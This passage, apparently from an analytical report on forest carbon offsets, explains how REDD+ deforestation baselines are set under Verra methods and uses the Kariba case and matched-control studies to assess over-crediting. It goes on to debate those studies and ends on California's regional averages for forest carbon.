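Developers have to test these maps on past data. A model fitted to clearing from 2001 to 2010, for example, predicts where clearing will occur from 2011 to 2020, and the analyst compares the prediction with what happened. The usual score, called the figure of merit, is the area that was both predicted and cleared, divided by the area that was predicted, cleared or both. If a model predicts 100 hectares, farmers clear 100 hectares and the two overlap on 20, the score is 20/180, or 11%.

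Early versions of VM0007 and VM0015 required scores of 40% to 80%, depending on the landscape. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) explain in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* that later versions tied the minimum to the share of the region that changed during the fitting period. Where farmers had cleared 3% of a region, a score of 3% was enough. They cite a review of nine projects whose baselines all passed, although the best score was 11.7% and three were below 1%. They concede that high scores are rare in academic work too, so the original thresholds may have been unrealistic. But if a model predicts the right total area of clearing and scores below 1%, about 98% of the clearing it predicts is in the wrong place.

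### Rules of the four methods

The table summarises the comparison by West and colleagues of the rules for unplanned deforestation, meaning clearing that no authority has approved.

| Method | Size of reference area | Permitted difference from the project | Models for the rate | Transfer to the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VM0006 | At least 250,000 ha, or the project's size if larger | Generally ±10% | Average or "beta regression" | In proportion, with a discount as forest becomes scarce |
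| VM0007 | By formula: about 60 times the size of a 1,000 ha project, falling to equal size at about 340,000 ha | Generally ±20% | Average; linear, exponential or logarithmic regression; population growth | Usually by risk map |
| VM0009 | At least the project's size | No fixed range | Logistic regression | In proportion |
| VM0015 | Suggested 20–40 times the project's size, or 5–7 times for projects over 100,000 ha | Generally ±10% | Average, linear or non-linear regression, simulation | By risk map |

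The percentages apply to features such as slope and elevation. VM0007 also uses a second reference area for the risk map, with a looser limit of ±30%.

The methods also differ in their statistical requirements. A regression under VM0007 must explain at least 75% of the variation in past clearing, or 50% if it uses population. Under VM0006, a developer who forecasts a rising trend must use the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. VM0009 and VM0015 have no comparable requirement. Beta regression is a model for shares between 0 and 1, but West and colleagues concluded from VM0006's equations that its "beta regression" is really a linear regression. The Carbon Credit Quality Initiative (CCQI), run by the Oeko-Institut and two environmental groups, lists only an average and a linear trend for VM0015, but the version that West and colleagues examined is more permissive.

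VM0009 has the most unusual model. Its logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to the share of the reference area that people have cleared by year t:

share cleared = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

The fitted numbers a and b set the curve's position and steepness. In its early part, the curve gets steeper every year. Suppose people had cleared 1.5% of a reference area ten years before the project and 10% by its start. The curve through those two points reaches 45% ten years after the start. The forecast is therefore 35 percentage points of clearing in that decade, up from 8.5 in the decade before.

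The curve can also create a jump at the start. It puts the cleared share at 10% in year zero, although the rules require the project's own land to be forest then. If the developer applies the curve directly, the baseline for a 1,000-hectare project shows 100 hectares cleared on the first day. CCQI (2024) gives both VM0009 and VM0006 the lowest of its five scores, which means it considers over-crediting of more than 30% likely.

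### Choices left to the developer

The choice of reference area probably matters most. VM0007 allows a reference area with up to 20% more road per square kilometre than the project, and roads lead to clearing. If a developer can't find enough similar land, the rules let it use a smaller area, then looser limits, then land under different policies. Under VM0009, the developer describes and justifies the similarities in writing. The Mai Ndombe project in the Democratic Republic of Congo used VM0009 with a reference area about 650 kilometres away, which West and colleagues describe as apparently more populated and closer to major markets.

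The developer can also partly choose which years count as the historical period. Under VM0007 the period can last from 7 to 12 years. Under VM0009 it can begin with an event such as the arrival of outside settlers or an economic boom, which the developer may establish through expert opinion. The developer then chooses between an average and a trend, selects any extra predictors, and sets the thresholds for classifying land as usable by farmers. For a risk map, the developer selects the input features and the algorithm. VM0007 and VM0015 require the developer to produce several maps and select the most accurate, but CCQI points out that all of them can come from one algorithm with different inputs, so the developer never has to compare algorithms.

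Other choices affect how forest and carbon are measured. The Mai Ndombe project counts land as forest if trees cover 10% of it, so most of the trees could disappear without the project recording any deforestation. Developers also choose the equations that convert trunk diameters into biomass. CCQI cites a 2023 review by Haya and colleagues, in which the developers' equations gave 15.4% more carbon than the average of the reviewers' best-fitting equations. This bias is substantial, but the choice of forecast can have a far larger effect.

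The invented 1,000-hectare project shows how much larger the forecast can be. Its developer uses VM0007 in a landscape where farms and forest are already mixed, so a risk map is optional. The reference area has 60,000 hectares of forest. Annual clearing there rose steadily over ten years, from 330 hectares to 870. The average was 600 hectares a year, or 1% of the forest, which would mean 10 hectares a year in the project. If annual clearing keeps rising by 60 hectares each year, it will average 1,200 hectares over the next decade, which would mean 20 hectares a year in the project. VM0007 permits either forecast when past clearing has risen like this.

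The developer could also use a risk map, which might place half the proportional share of clearing in the project, or one and a half times that share. In every case the project loses 5 hectares a year, and the carbon density and deductions do not change.

| Credits for sale over ten years | Map places half the proportional share in the project | Proportional share | Map places one and a half times the share in the project |
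|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past clearing | 0 | 12,960 | 25,920 |
| Trend in past clearing | 12,960 | 38,880 | 64,800 |

Switching from the average to the trend triples the credits, and a favourable map raises them to five times the original figure. The developer has reported all past clearing truthfully, and an auditor checking the file against the rules would find nothing wrong with any of these forecasts, provided the map passes its accuracy test.

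### Four real forests under all four methods

West and colleagues measured this freedom on four projects, each certified under a different method. They rebuilt each project's baseline under all four methods, using two variants of every method except VM0009, for a total of seven alternative baselines per project. For the risk maps, they used two learned models from TerrSet, a program popular with project developers. One was a small neural network, and the other, SimWeight, scores a pixel by its similarity to pixels where people had already cleared the forest.

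| Predicted clearing in the first five years (ha) | Official baseline | VM0006 (higher variant) | VM0007, neural network | VM0007, SimWeight | VM0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3,199 | 354 | 8,713 | 320 | 2,649 |
| Colombia | 6,428 | 900 | 1,955 | 1,265 | 2,373 |
| DR Congo | 30,544 | 10,535 | 23,970 | 28,887 | 21,799 |
| Peru | 17,056 | 3,742 | 2,843 | 11,853 | 21,466 |

Over the whole period studied, the highest alternative was about 3 times the lowest in Colombia, 5 times in DR Congo, 24 times in Brazil and 25 times in Peru. The ratio averaged more than 14. VM0015 gave results close to those of VM0007 when both used the same algorithm.

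The Brazilian row contains the most direct evidence about machine learning, because its two VM0007 baselines use the same method, history and regional rate of clearing. The neural network places 27 times as much clearing in the project as SimWeight does. In Peru, SimWeight places about four times as much clearing in the project as the network does. Neither algorithm always gives the developer the higher baseline, but a developer who runs both can see which one pays better before choosing.

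By the end of the period, 23 of the 28 alternatives were below the official baseline. Later changes in politics or prices cannot explain this, because the alternatives, like the official baselines, are forecasts from data that predate the projects. Differences in data could explain part of it, since the researchers used their own forest maps and, for DR Congo, a new reference area around the project. In Colombia the official baseline was nearly three times the highest alternative, so the choice among these methods cannot explain the gap. The 28 alternatives are also not independent, since VM0007 and VM0015 largely repeat each other. The study covered only four projects, and Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, funded it. It therefore supports the claim that the rules permit very different baselines more strongly than the claim that developers usually choose a high one.

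Even if developers erred equally in both directions, the errors would not cancel out across the market. CCQI explains that a project with an inflated baseline has more credits to sell and can undercut its competitors, while one with too low a baseline may earn nothing and close.

### Kariba

The Kariba project, owned by Carbon Green Investments (CGI), covers more than 750,000 hectares in northern Zimbabwe. Its first crediting period ran from July 2011 to June 2021. South Pole, a Swiss carbon firm, modelled the deforestation, handled the monitoring and reporting, and found buyers. South Pole reported in *The real facts on Kariba REDD+* (2023) that it received 25% of the sales revenue for this work. The firm therefore earned more if its forecast of deforestation was high.

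The project used VM0009 and its S-shaped curve. BeZero Carbon, a firm that rates credits, estimates that the baseline assumed a loss of about 3% of the forest a year. National deforestation was about 2% a year at the time and rising, and it was particularly high on communal land like the project's. A high forecast was therefore defensible in 2011, but later clearing in the reference area was well below what the curve predicted.

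South Pole acknowledged in January 2023 that the observed deforestation rate would probably be lower than predicted, and it held back credits from 2019 to 2021. It also argued that VM0009 corrects itself. At the end of the first ten years, the developer compares the forecast with observed clearing in the reference area, and a project that has received too many credits gets fewer in later years. On this basis, the firm published *Kariba REDD+ has not over-issued, nor will it ever over-issue, carbon credits* (2023) the following month. It had sold about 23 million credits and expected even a cautious revision to support that number.

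Verra suspended the project in October 2023, after an investigation by the *New Yorker*, and announced the results of its carbon review in September 2025.

| Kariba credits | Number |
|---|---|
| Verified in total | 41,955,689 |
| Issued for sale or use | 26,822,953 |
| Verified but not yet issued | 10,083,263 |
| Placed in the reserve | 5,049,473 |
| Excess among the issued credits | 15,220,520 |
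| Excess credits already used | 10,321,531 |
| Excess credits still unused | 4,898,989 |

The excess is 57% of the credits issued. The revised baseline supports the remaining 11.6 million, about half of what South Pole had sold. In its announcement, Verra reported the gap in credits but not the predicted and observed hectares.

The revised figure still depends on the developer's reference area. Verra replaced the clearing predicted there with the clearing observed, which corrects the forecast but cannot establish whether the reference area faced the same threat as the project. Several rating agencies estimate a larger excess, according to Badgley and colleagues. Independent estimates for other projects, which use different comparison land, also indicate heavy over-crediting.

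The self-correction failed because CGI had withdrawn Kariba from the registry in 2024. With no future credits to reduce, Verra asked CGI to buy 15.2 million credits from other projects and cancel them, and invited holders of the 4.9 million unused credits to cancel theirs. The 10.3 million used credits remain valid in the registry, so the companies that used them don't have to replace them. Verra also deleted the unissued credits and cancelled Kariba's share of the reserve. Neither step makes up for the excess, since no one had used the unissued credits and the reserve is meant to cover later forest loss.

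CGI disputed the demand. In a reply quoted in NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates*, it complained that Verra had supplied no detailed evidence and noted that the credits had passed five audits. South Pole cancelled 2.5 million credits, leaving about 12.7 million excess credits. Badgley and colleagues estimated that replacing just the used credits would cost around $37 million at the price of the lowest-rated REDD+ credits, while Verra entered 2025 with less than $24 million in net assets. They argue that the rules reward this kind of exit, because a developer that has sold its excess credits can either stay and run the project for years with little new income or leave and keep the money.

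The withdrawal also limited Verra's separate review of trophy hunting, finances and revenue sharing with local communities. The auditors found no breach of the rules, but they could re-examine only the evidence from their original audits.

### Why better sensing does not fix the baseline

Kariba's forecast would have been wrong even with perfect satellite images of past clearing. Calyx Global's *Why better technology is not (the) key to fixing REDD credits* argues that this is typical. The firm judges that 60% of REDD baselines are at least 100% too high, 40% are at least 200% too high, and 30% are more than 300% too high. It has found some that are over 1,000% too high. A baseline that is 100% too high at least doubles the credits, and in the invented project it triples them.

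Calyx Global finds differences between developers' forest data and independent data, but they are much smaller than the errors in baselines. According to the firm, measurement errors are rarely as large because anyone can check a claim that a forest holds three times its real biomass. That kind of check isn't possible for a forecast of clearing.

Calyx Global sells ratings of carbon credits and benefits if buyers decide that satellite data cannot replace an assessor. It also cannot directly observe the true baseline, so its percentages compare one estimate with another. CCQI notes that rating firms disagree: Calyx Global found a conservative baseline in only 4 of the 73 projects it assessed, while a competitor judged 31% of projects to be of high quality. These figures measure slightly different things, but they are a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

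The argument does not depend on them, though it understates one role of sensing. Analysts use satellites to measure past clearing in the reference area, so false alarms can inflate the baseline. They can correct that error by checking a random sample of points, but the sample cannot show whether the trend will continue or whether the reference area resembles the project.

### The case for local knowledge

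Developers have a serious argument for making the forecast themselves. People who work in a district may know that a road is coming, that a mining company has applied for a concession or that an armed group keeps settlers away. A national model may have no data on these things. The effect of each feature can also vary by region. For example, distance to a river may predict clearing well where settlers travel by boat but poorly where they come by road. A model fitted to local clearings can capture a pattern like this that a national model averages away. Biomass models, too, generally did worse in regions missing from their training data.

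Critics of the old methods accept part of this. Calyx Global writes that developers are "best placed" to draw risk maps, but it wants an independent party to make the final decision. West and colleagues acknowledge that developers may know of reasons a forest is unlikely to be cleared that a jurisdiction-wide map misses, but they worry that developers would enrol exactly that land. They also suggest that a carefully designed and tested simulation could give a more reliable baseline. South Pole, defending Kariba, adds that few proven methods existed when the project began and that any forecast of human behaviour is uncertain.

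The same knowledge helps a developer inflate the baseline. A developer who knows that a road will miss the project can choose a reference area beside the road, and the registry sees only two areas with similar slopes and soils. The validation scores also offer little support for the local maps in use, since the best of the nine reviewed projects scored 11.7%. A fair test would compare how well each developer's map and an independent map predict the same past clearing, on land outside the project where the developer gains nothing from a high forecast.

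## Testing the predictions against comparable land

Once the crediting years have passed, researchers can check a developer's forecast against similar forest that had no project. They measure how much of that forest people cleared and use the result as the baseline. Crop prices, new roads and changes of government affect the comparison land too, so nobody has to predict them. The check works only if the comparison land faced the same threat as the project. Six evaluations of this kind, covering 44 REDD+ projects, found that most slowed deforestation, but together they avoided only about a tenth of what they claimed.

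### Matching pixels

A matched control is land that researchers select because it resembles a project. A group based mainly in Cambridge developed one selection method, PACT (Permanent Additional Carbon Tonne). *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's steps and combines PACT's results with those of five other evaluations.

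PACT uses a European Union map that gives the state of every 30-metre pixel of tropical moist forest in each year since 1990. The analyst lays a grid of sample points over the project, usually one for every 4 hectares. For each point she records covariates, the features that affect the risk of clearing. They include elevation, slope and the travel time to the nearest healthcare facility, a stand-in for access to markets. She also records how much of the land within a kilometre was undisturbed forest and how much was cleared, at the project's start and five and ten years earlier.

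The candidate pixels for comparison are in the same country and ecological region as the project, between 5 and 2,000 kilometres away. The analyst excludes land within 5 kilometres of any REDD+ project, because projects can push clearing onto nearby land, which could distort the comparison. She also excludes pixels with characteristics well outside the project's range, such as those more than 200 metres above its highest point.

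Software then takes a random tenth of the project's points and finds a partner for each. The partner must have been in the same state as the project point (undisturbed forest, for example) at all three dates. Among the pixels that qualify, the software picks the one with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, a measure that scales each difference by the feature's standard deviation and adjusts for correlations between features. Suppose elevation has a standard deviation of 200 metres and travel time one of 60 minutes, and the two are uncorrelated. A pixel that is 100 metres higher and 30 minutes farther away has a distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. A pixel at the same height but 60 minutes farther away has a distance of 1, so the software chooses the first. If elevation and travel time instead have a correlation of 0.8, the first pixel's distance falls to 0.53, because higher land is then expected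 to be more remote. The software removes each chosen pixel from the pool before it looks for the next partner.

Every pair can be close and the whole set still lean in one direction. The analyst therefore compares the averages of the two groups for each feature:

standardised difference = (control average − project average) / typical standard deviation

She discards the set if the difference on any feature falls outside −0.25 to 0.25 standard deviations. If the project's points are on average 10 hours from a clinic, the controls are 9 hours away and the standard deviation is 5 hours, the difference is −0.2 and the set passes. If the controls were 8 hours away, the difference would be −0.4 and the set would fail.

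The software repeats the matching 100 times with new random samples, and the analyst averages the sets that pass. The invented 1,000-hectare project would have 250 sample points, with 25 in each set. If the matched pixels lose 1% of their forest a year, the baseline is 10 hectares instead of the developer's 20, which again gives an over-crediting ratio of 3. But the 5 hectares of avoided clearing correspond to only one or two of the 250 points, so the analyst needs several years of data to draw firm conclusions about a project this small.

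### Weighted combinations of larger areas

A synthetic control is a weighted average of a few larger areas. The analyst chooses the weights so that the average matches the project's past forest loss. Suppose that before a project began, its land lost 20 hectares of forest a year, while area X lost 10 and area Y lost 40. Two thirds of X plus one third of Y gives 20. If X goes on losing 10 hectares a year and Y starts losing 70, the synthetic control loses 30. If the project still loses 20, it has avoided 10 hectares of loss a year.

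This method can account for influences that are missing from the covariates, as long as they also affected past clearing. With so few areas, though, an unusual one can dominate the result. If a local gold rush sharply increased forest loss in Y, the analyst would credit the project with preventing similar losses, even though the gold rush might never have reached it.

### Results of the separate evaluations

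In 2020 a team led by Thales West published synthetic controls for 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon, building each control from two to nine rural properties. According to Verra's summary, the team found reduced forest loss in only four of the projects.

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, extended the approach to 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. They dropped sites with poor controls, and six of the remaining 26 showed evidence of reduced clearing. Eighteen projects had published enough data for a comparison with their credits. Their developers had expected to earn up to 89 million credits by 2020, and the controls supported 5.5 million of them, or about 6%. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023)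 covered the published version, in which about 94% of the credits did not represent real reductions. Verra replied that the methods were flawed, though it was already overhauling its own rules.

Guizar-Coutiño and four co-authors had reached a more favourable result in 2022 by matching pixels. Deforestation was lower than in the controls at 34 of 40 projects, and 47% lower overall in the first five years. The absolute saving was small, because the controls lost only about 0.4% of their forest a year. The projects lost about 0.2%, a difference of about one hectare in 500 each year.

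A larger reanalysis by Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, replaced the pixels with plots of about 7 hectares and compared nine statistical models. For the matching, the team used a learned model, a random forest, to estimate from each plot's features how likely it was to belong to a project, then paired plots with similar probabilities. In the 36 projects with good matches, deforestation was on average 0.26 percentage points a year lower than in the controls. The team could also find the developers' claims for 23 of these projects. The claims totalled about 123,100 hectares of avoided deforestation, 3.9 times the team's estimate of 31,800. Two projects accounted for almost half of the claimed area, and five claimed less than the team estimated they had achieved.

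*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic controls for 52 projects in 12 countries. Only a minority of the project units showed statistically significant effects. iDiv, the German research centre where one team member works, says many of the underperforming projects still delivered partial climate gains.

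### Forty-four projects together

Swinfield and colleagues averaged the available estimates for each project and compared the average with the avoided deforestation in the project's own monitoring reports. The 44 projects they studied make up 45% of those that had produced credits by 2020.

Thirty-six of the projects had less clearing than their controls and eight had more. The researchers could calculate confidence intervals for the 42 projects that had more than one estimate. Among these, the reduction in clearing was statistically significant for 12 and over-crediting was statistically significant for 32. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru had claimed less than they achieved.

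The researchers report two over-crediting ratios, a mean of 4.1 for individual projects and 10.7 for the whole portfolio. An example with four hypothetical projects shows how the same data can produce such different figures.

| Project | Claimed (hectares) | Estimated from controls (hectares) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| B | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| C | 4,000 | 400 | 10 |
| D | 100 | −50 | undefined |
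| Total | 4,500 | 500 | 9 |

The mean of the three defined ratios is 5. It weights tiny project A and huge project C equally, and it leaves out D, where clearing was worse than in the controls. The portfolio ratio divides one total by the other, so it includes D's negative result and depends mostly on C. Without C, it would be 500/100, or 5.

The real data show much the same pattern. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the portfolio ratio falls from 10.7 to about 4.0. The mean ratio is more relevant to a buyer who picks a project at random, though it excludes the eight projects with no estimated benefit. The portfolio ratio is more relevant to the effect on the atmosphere because it counts every hectare claimed. Both ratios compare areas of avoided clearing and leave out any further error in carbon per hectare.

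The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 2.7 to 7.0 for the mean and from 5.4 to 26.5 for the portfolio. Swinfield and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly drawing random samples from the projects, so the intervals reflect chance variation in which projects were included, but not any error that all six evaluations share. Three of the six use the same European Union map, and two use another global map. The research teams also overlap, with West and Guizar-Coutiño among the co-authors of the synthesis. Several other co-authors are founders or trustees of Canopy PACT, an initiative to bring such methods into credit markets.

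### Where the excess came from

For 17 projects, Swinfield and colleagues had enough information to trace the sources of the gap between the two estimates. They started with the result from matched controls and replaced one part of the calculation at a time with the developers' version. The figures below are median percentages of the forest per year.

| Basis of the estimate | Avoided clearing | Share of the gap |
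|---|---|---|
| Matched controls, with all clearing measured on the EU map | 0.18 | – |
| Developers' figures for clearing inside the project | 0.20 | +2% |
| Developers' reference areas in place of matched controls | 0.64 | +57% |
| Clearing in reference areas scaled down to match developers' maps | 0.35 | −37% |
| Developers' certified claims | 0.95 | +78% |

The total gap is 0.77 percentage points (0.95 − 0.18). Using the developers' reference areas adds 0.44 points, or 57% of the gap. The scaling step subtracts 0.29 points because developers' maps generally recorded less clearing than the EU map. The researchers attribute the remaining 0.60 points to the developers' forecasting models.

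The reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with, differences that usually mean more clearing. At one project in Peru, travel time averaged 13.8 hours in the adjacent reference area and 25.5 in the project, and forest covered 78% of the reference area and 95% of the project. In 82% of the projects, the reference area included places more accessible than anywhere in the project. One sentence in the paper's results says that reference areas had "lower exposure to deforestation", which is the reverse of what the data show. The paper's discussion states the direction correctly, as does a co-author's account, Madhavapeddy's *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (2026).

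The split between reference areas and forecasting is much less certain than the percentages make it seem, because project documents do not report how much clearing the developers' maps showed in the reference areas. Swinfield and colleagues had to infer it. Inside the projects, the developers' maps typically showed 0.58 times as much clearing as the EU map, so they applied that factor to the reference areas. But a developer gains from finding little clearing inside a project and a lot in its reference area, so the factor may not hold there. Without the scaling step, forecasting accounts for only 0.31 points, or 40% of the gap.

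The amount each step adds also depends on the order of the steps. If the researchers had scaled the clearing down before swapping in the reference areas, the swap would have added about 0.26 points instead of 0.44, and its share would have been roughly a third.

The team also measured clearing over different periods, according to the paper's methods. For the reference areas, it used the historical period on which developers based their forecasts, and for the controls, it used the project period. The 57% therefore combines the effect of choosing different land with any change in clearing between the two periods. If clearing slowed across a whole region, some of the 57% comes from the developers' assumption that past clearing rates would continue, which is a forecasting error.

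The sample is also small, at 17 projects. Median clearing was 0.69% a year in the reference areas and 0.41% in the controls, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Swinfield and colleagues describe the uncertainty of the allocation as considerable.

None of these problems affects the 2% of the gap attributed to clearing measured inside the project. The other 98% comes from the baseline, however one divides it between the choice of land, the maps of that land and the forecast. Developers also had better options under the rules. For the four projects whose baselines West, Bomfim and Haya rebuilt, estimates made under VM0006 did not differ significantly from those based on controls.

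### The dispute over forest maps

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues called for the 2023 study by West and colleagues to be retracted or heavily revised, and raised objections specific enough to test. Several of these critics work for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sits on an advisory group at Verra.

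One objection is that the 2023 study counted pixels on Global Forest Change, a worldwide map whose makers warn against using it this way. Suppose the map detects a share D of real clearing and wrongly flags a share F of standing forest, and both shares are the same in the project and its controls. Then:

measured benefit = true benefit × (D − F)

For wet tropical forest, the map makers report 0.83 for D and 0.002 for F, so the map understates the benefit by 17%. For the dry woodlands of eastern and southern Africa, Mitchard and colleagues use another study's figures of 0.19 for D and 0.08 for F, which means the map understates the benefit by 89%.

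They also found two apparent calculation errors. The study compared its results with the credits developers had expected (89 million) instead of those Verra had issued (65 million), and it used too low a figure for the carbon saved per hectare. Correcting both raises the share of credits with a real benefit from 6.1% to 9.8%. Correcting for the map's error in wet forest as well would raise it to about 12%, so nearly nine tenths of the credits would lack support even using the critics' own figures for wet forest.

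In dry woodland, the map error could completely change the result. But the average reduction that West and colleagues found in Africa was not statistically significant, and multiplying it by nine also multiplies its margin of error by nine. The pixel-matching studies cannot resolve this, because the EU map covers only moist forest. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues excluded 22 of 71 projects for having too little undisturbed moist forest, and 33 of the 36 projects in their main analysis are in the Americas. The evidence of over-crediting is therefore weakest for projects in dry African woodland. Kariba is one of these projects, but the evidence against it comes from clearing observed in its own reference area.

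Swinfield and colleagues compared maps of forest loss inside 36 projects and found a median loss of 0.26% a year on the EU map and 0.17% on the developers' maps. This contradicts another argument from developers' defenders, that global maps miss clearing that local maps detect. One likely reason for the difference is that the EU map records every disturbance, while developers often compare images from two dates and can miss forest that was cut and grew back. When the researchers used a broader definition of forest and counted only lasting losses, the difference was no longer significant.

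This is good evidence about the EU map but little evidence about Global Forest Change, which Mitchard and colleagues criticised. The researchers also couldn't repeat the test in the reference areas. They think classification errors probably differ little between a project and its reference area unless the forests differ in species or fragmentation. But they found that reference areas had less forest, which often means the forest is more fragmented.

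Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy* offers a different reply, based on one project that Mitchard and colleagues discuss. In the six years before the project, the deforestation rate rose by 20% at most, while the developer's baseline rose by 100% to 300% every year. A map that misses a constant share of clearing understates the total but still shows the correct rate of growth, so this error could not explain such a steep baseline.

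### The dispute over control sites

Verra argued in its 2023 review that the synthetic controls relied on simple physical features and ignored farming practices, local economies and access to technology. It also objected to the small number of areas in each control, as few as one in the 2023 study. Mitchard and colleagues add that the controls left out distance to roads, which an earlier review had identified as the most important predictor of deforestation. They also give examples of poor matches. The 2023 study compared every Colombian project with land on the other side of the Andes. For a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, three of the four comparison areas were in savanna, and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. The project was a logging concession, but none of the comparison land was.

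Most of this criticism is fair, but distance alone is a weak argument, because the Congolese project is Mai Ndombe, and its own reference area was about as far away.

The critics also reran the study's validation test. West and colleagues had built each synthetic control from part of the historical record and checked whether it predicted the rest. A control passed if its predicted clearing differed from the project's actual clearing by less than 0.5% of the project's area. This standard is loose, because ten of the project areas had lost less than 0.5% of their forest in total before the project began. Of the 30 controls, 24 failed at least one of two stricter tests from the statistical literature. Removing one filter from the selection of comparison areas reversed the result for seven project areas. At one Colombian project, the estimate changed from 7,000 hectares less clearing than the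 control to 2,500 hectares more.

These results are good reasons to distrust the 2023 study's findings on any single project. They are a weaker defence of the credits, because researchers have since studied many of the same projects using pixel-based matching, which Mitchard and colleagues recommend as a better method. PACT compares each project with thousands of pixels in the same ecological region, and its controls did not differ meaningfully from the 17 projects on any recorded feature. Verra itself judged the 2022 study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues to be moderately reliable. The 2026 reanalysis by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues gave very similar average reductions, and the developers' claims were still 3.9 times too high.

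Verra argues that a project's land has almost no past clearing, so researchers looking for similar land may choose forest that nobody was going to cut, while developers choose forest that someone is about to cut. Matched controls would indeed miss a threat that had only just appeared. But the controls in the 17-project comparison lost 0.41% of their forest a year, so they were not all safe from clearing. PACT also matches on travel time and on clearing within a kilometre, both of which reflect pressure from nearby farms and roads.

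### Conflicting results for the same project

Verra also compared the studies project by project. By its count, the 2020 and 2022 studies reached the same conclusion for only 5 of 12 Brazilian projects, and the 2022 and 2023 studies agreed on only 3 of 10 others, for a total of 8 agreements out of 22, roughly what chance would produce.

Some of this disagreement arises from giving yes-or-no answers about small effects. Suppose a project really avoids 0.2% of clearing a year and claims 0.95%, and each study has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. About one study in six would wrongly find that clearing had increased, but almost none would support the claim. The synthesis shows the same pattern. Its estimates agree closely enough to establish over-crediting at 32 projects but a real reduction at only 12.

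The earlier studies disagree more than the estimates in this example would, so their errors must be larger or partly systematic. A registry could not safely use any one of these estimates alone to decide how many credits a particular project deserves. Swinfield and colleagues recommend considering results from several methods, and suggest that buyers spread purchases over several projects or that issuers hold back some credits as a margin of safety.

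### Differences that no map records

Matching can only balance the features that researchers have measured. An unmeasured factor, such as a planned road, may affect both the danger to a forest and a developer's decision to start a project there. Statisticians call such a factor an unobserved confounder. If projects tend to be in places with an unmeasured threat, the matched controls will lose less forest than the project areas would have lost without the projects, and the projects will look less effective than they are.

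The hidden threat would have to be large to explain the gap in the 17-project comparison. If it affected half of the project land and none of the control land, it would have to raise the clearing rate there by about 1.5 percentage points a year, nearly four times the controls' total rate of loss.

Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues examined the problem more formally, using a type of analysis that dates from the debate over smoking in the 1950s. Some statisticians suspected that a shared genetic cause explained why smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer. Others replied that such a cause would have to be nine times as common among smokers, which seemed implausible. The team used travel time as the benchmark because it was the strongest of the measured confounders. They asked how many of the 23 projects' claims could be correct if a hidden factor were as closely linked as travel time to both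 deforestation and the location of projects, or two or three times as closely.

| Strength of the hidden factor compared with travel time | Projects whose claims it could support (of 23) |
|---|---|
| No hidden factor | 5 |
| Equally strong | 10 |
| Twice as strong | 15 |
| Three times as strong | 17 |

The paper's title says that unobserved confounders "cannot explain" over-crediting, which is a stronger claim than this table supports. An unobserved factor twice as strong as travel time could support most of the individual claims. The researchers reply that nobody has identified such a factor, and that even one three times as strong as travel time could not account for the projects with the largest gaps. Since a few large projects make up so much of the total, the evidence of over-crediting is stronger for the market as a whole than for many individual projects. The analysis also assumes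 fairly simple relationships, and the result could change if unobserved and measured factors reinforce each other.

The measured features also have weaknesses. PACT uses travel times from 2019, although most of the projects began earlier and may have changed local transport. Travel time to healthcare is a rough guide to the value of cleared land, because a clinic is not always near a sawmill or a cattle market. Leakage is unlikely to explain the gap, because if a project pushes loggers onto the control land, the controls lose more forest and the project looks more effective than it was.

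In their 2023 study, West and colleagues also tried to account for hidden differences by comparing active projects with land where developers would later start projects. Whatever attracts developers to a forest should be present in both groups, even if no map shows it. The estimated effects ranged from a reduction of 0.06 percentage points a year to an increase of 0.10, and none was statistically significant. With so few projects, the test could easily miss a modest benefit, and land that enrolled later may have come under threat later. Still, the results show no sign of a large benefit that ordinary controls had missed.

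A hidden factor could also make the projects look better than they were. The sensitivity analysis covers only hidden factors that would help the developers' case, but the measured features show the opposite pattern, since remote land is both less threatened and more likely to become a project. If landowners also know their forest is safe for reasons that no map shows, such as poor soil or an owner unwilling to sell, the matched controls would lose more forest than the project land would have without the project, and over-crediting would be greater than these studies estimate.

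## Regional averages and selective enrolment in California

Developers of tropical projects could inflate a baseline by choosing a convenient reference area or forecasting model. Forest owners in California's programme have much less control over the baseline. The state regulator, CARB, publishes the average carbon stock for each type of forest in each region, and the baseline for a forest that starts above the average cannot be set below that average. But owners still decide which forests to enrol, and nearly all the forests they have enrolled were already above average. Sellers can therefore still influence crediting through selection, even when they have little control over the model.

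### Credits on the first day

Most of California's forest credits come from "improved forest management", in which the owner of a working forest promises to store more carbon, for example by waiting longer between harvests. The owner measures the forest's carbon stock at the start and submits a scenario of how it would be harvested over the next 100 years without income from credits. The project immediately earns credits for the difference between the initial stock and the average stock in that scenario, less deductions. Later growth earns more credits.

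The published average, which CARB calls "common practice", sets a floor for the scenario. It comes from US Forest Service field plots across the country. Suppose a forest starts with 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare in a region where similar private forests average 300. Its owner can claim up to 200 credits per hectare in the first round, on the theory that without the payment the forest would have averaged 300 tonnes per hectare over the century.

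Badgley and colleagues found that about 90% of projects reported a baseline at the floor or within 5% of it. According to one project's documents, its developer used linear optimisation, a mathematical search for the best permitted plan, to bring the harvest scenario as close to the floor as possible. Of the 74 projects that had entered under the final rules by September 2020, 72 started above the regional average. By then the state had issued 193 million credits of all kinds, and 121 million of them were for carbon that was already standing when an improved-management project began.

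### Why an accurate average still over-credits

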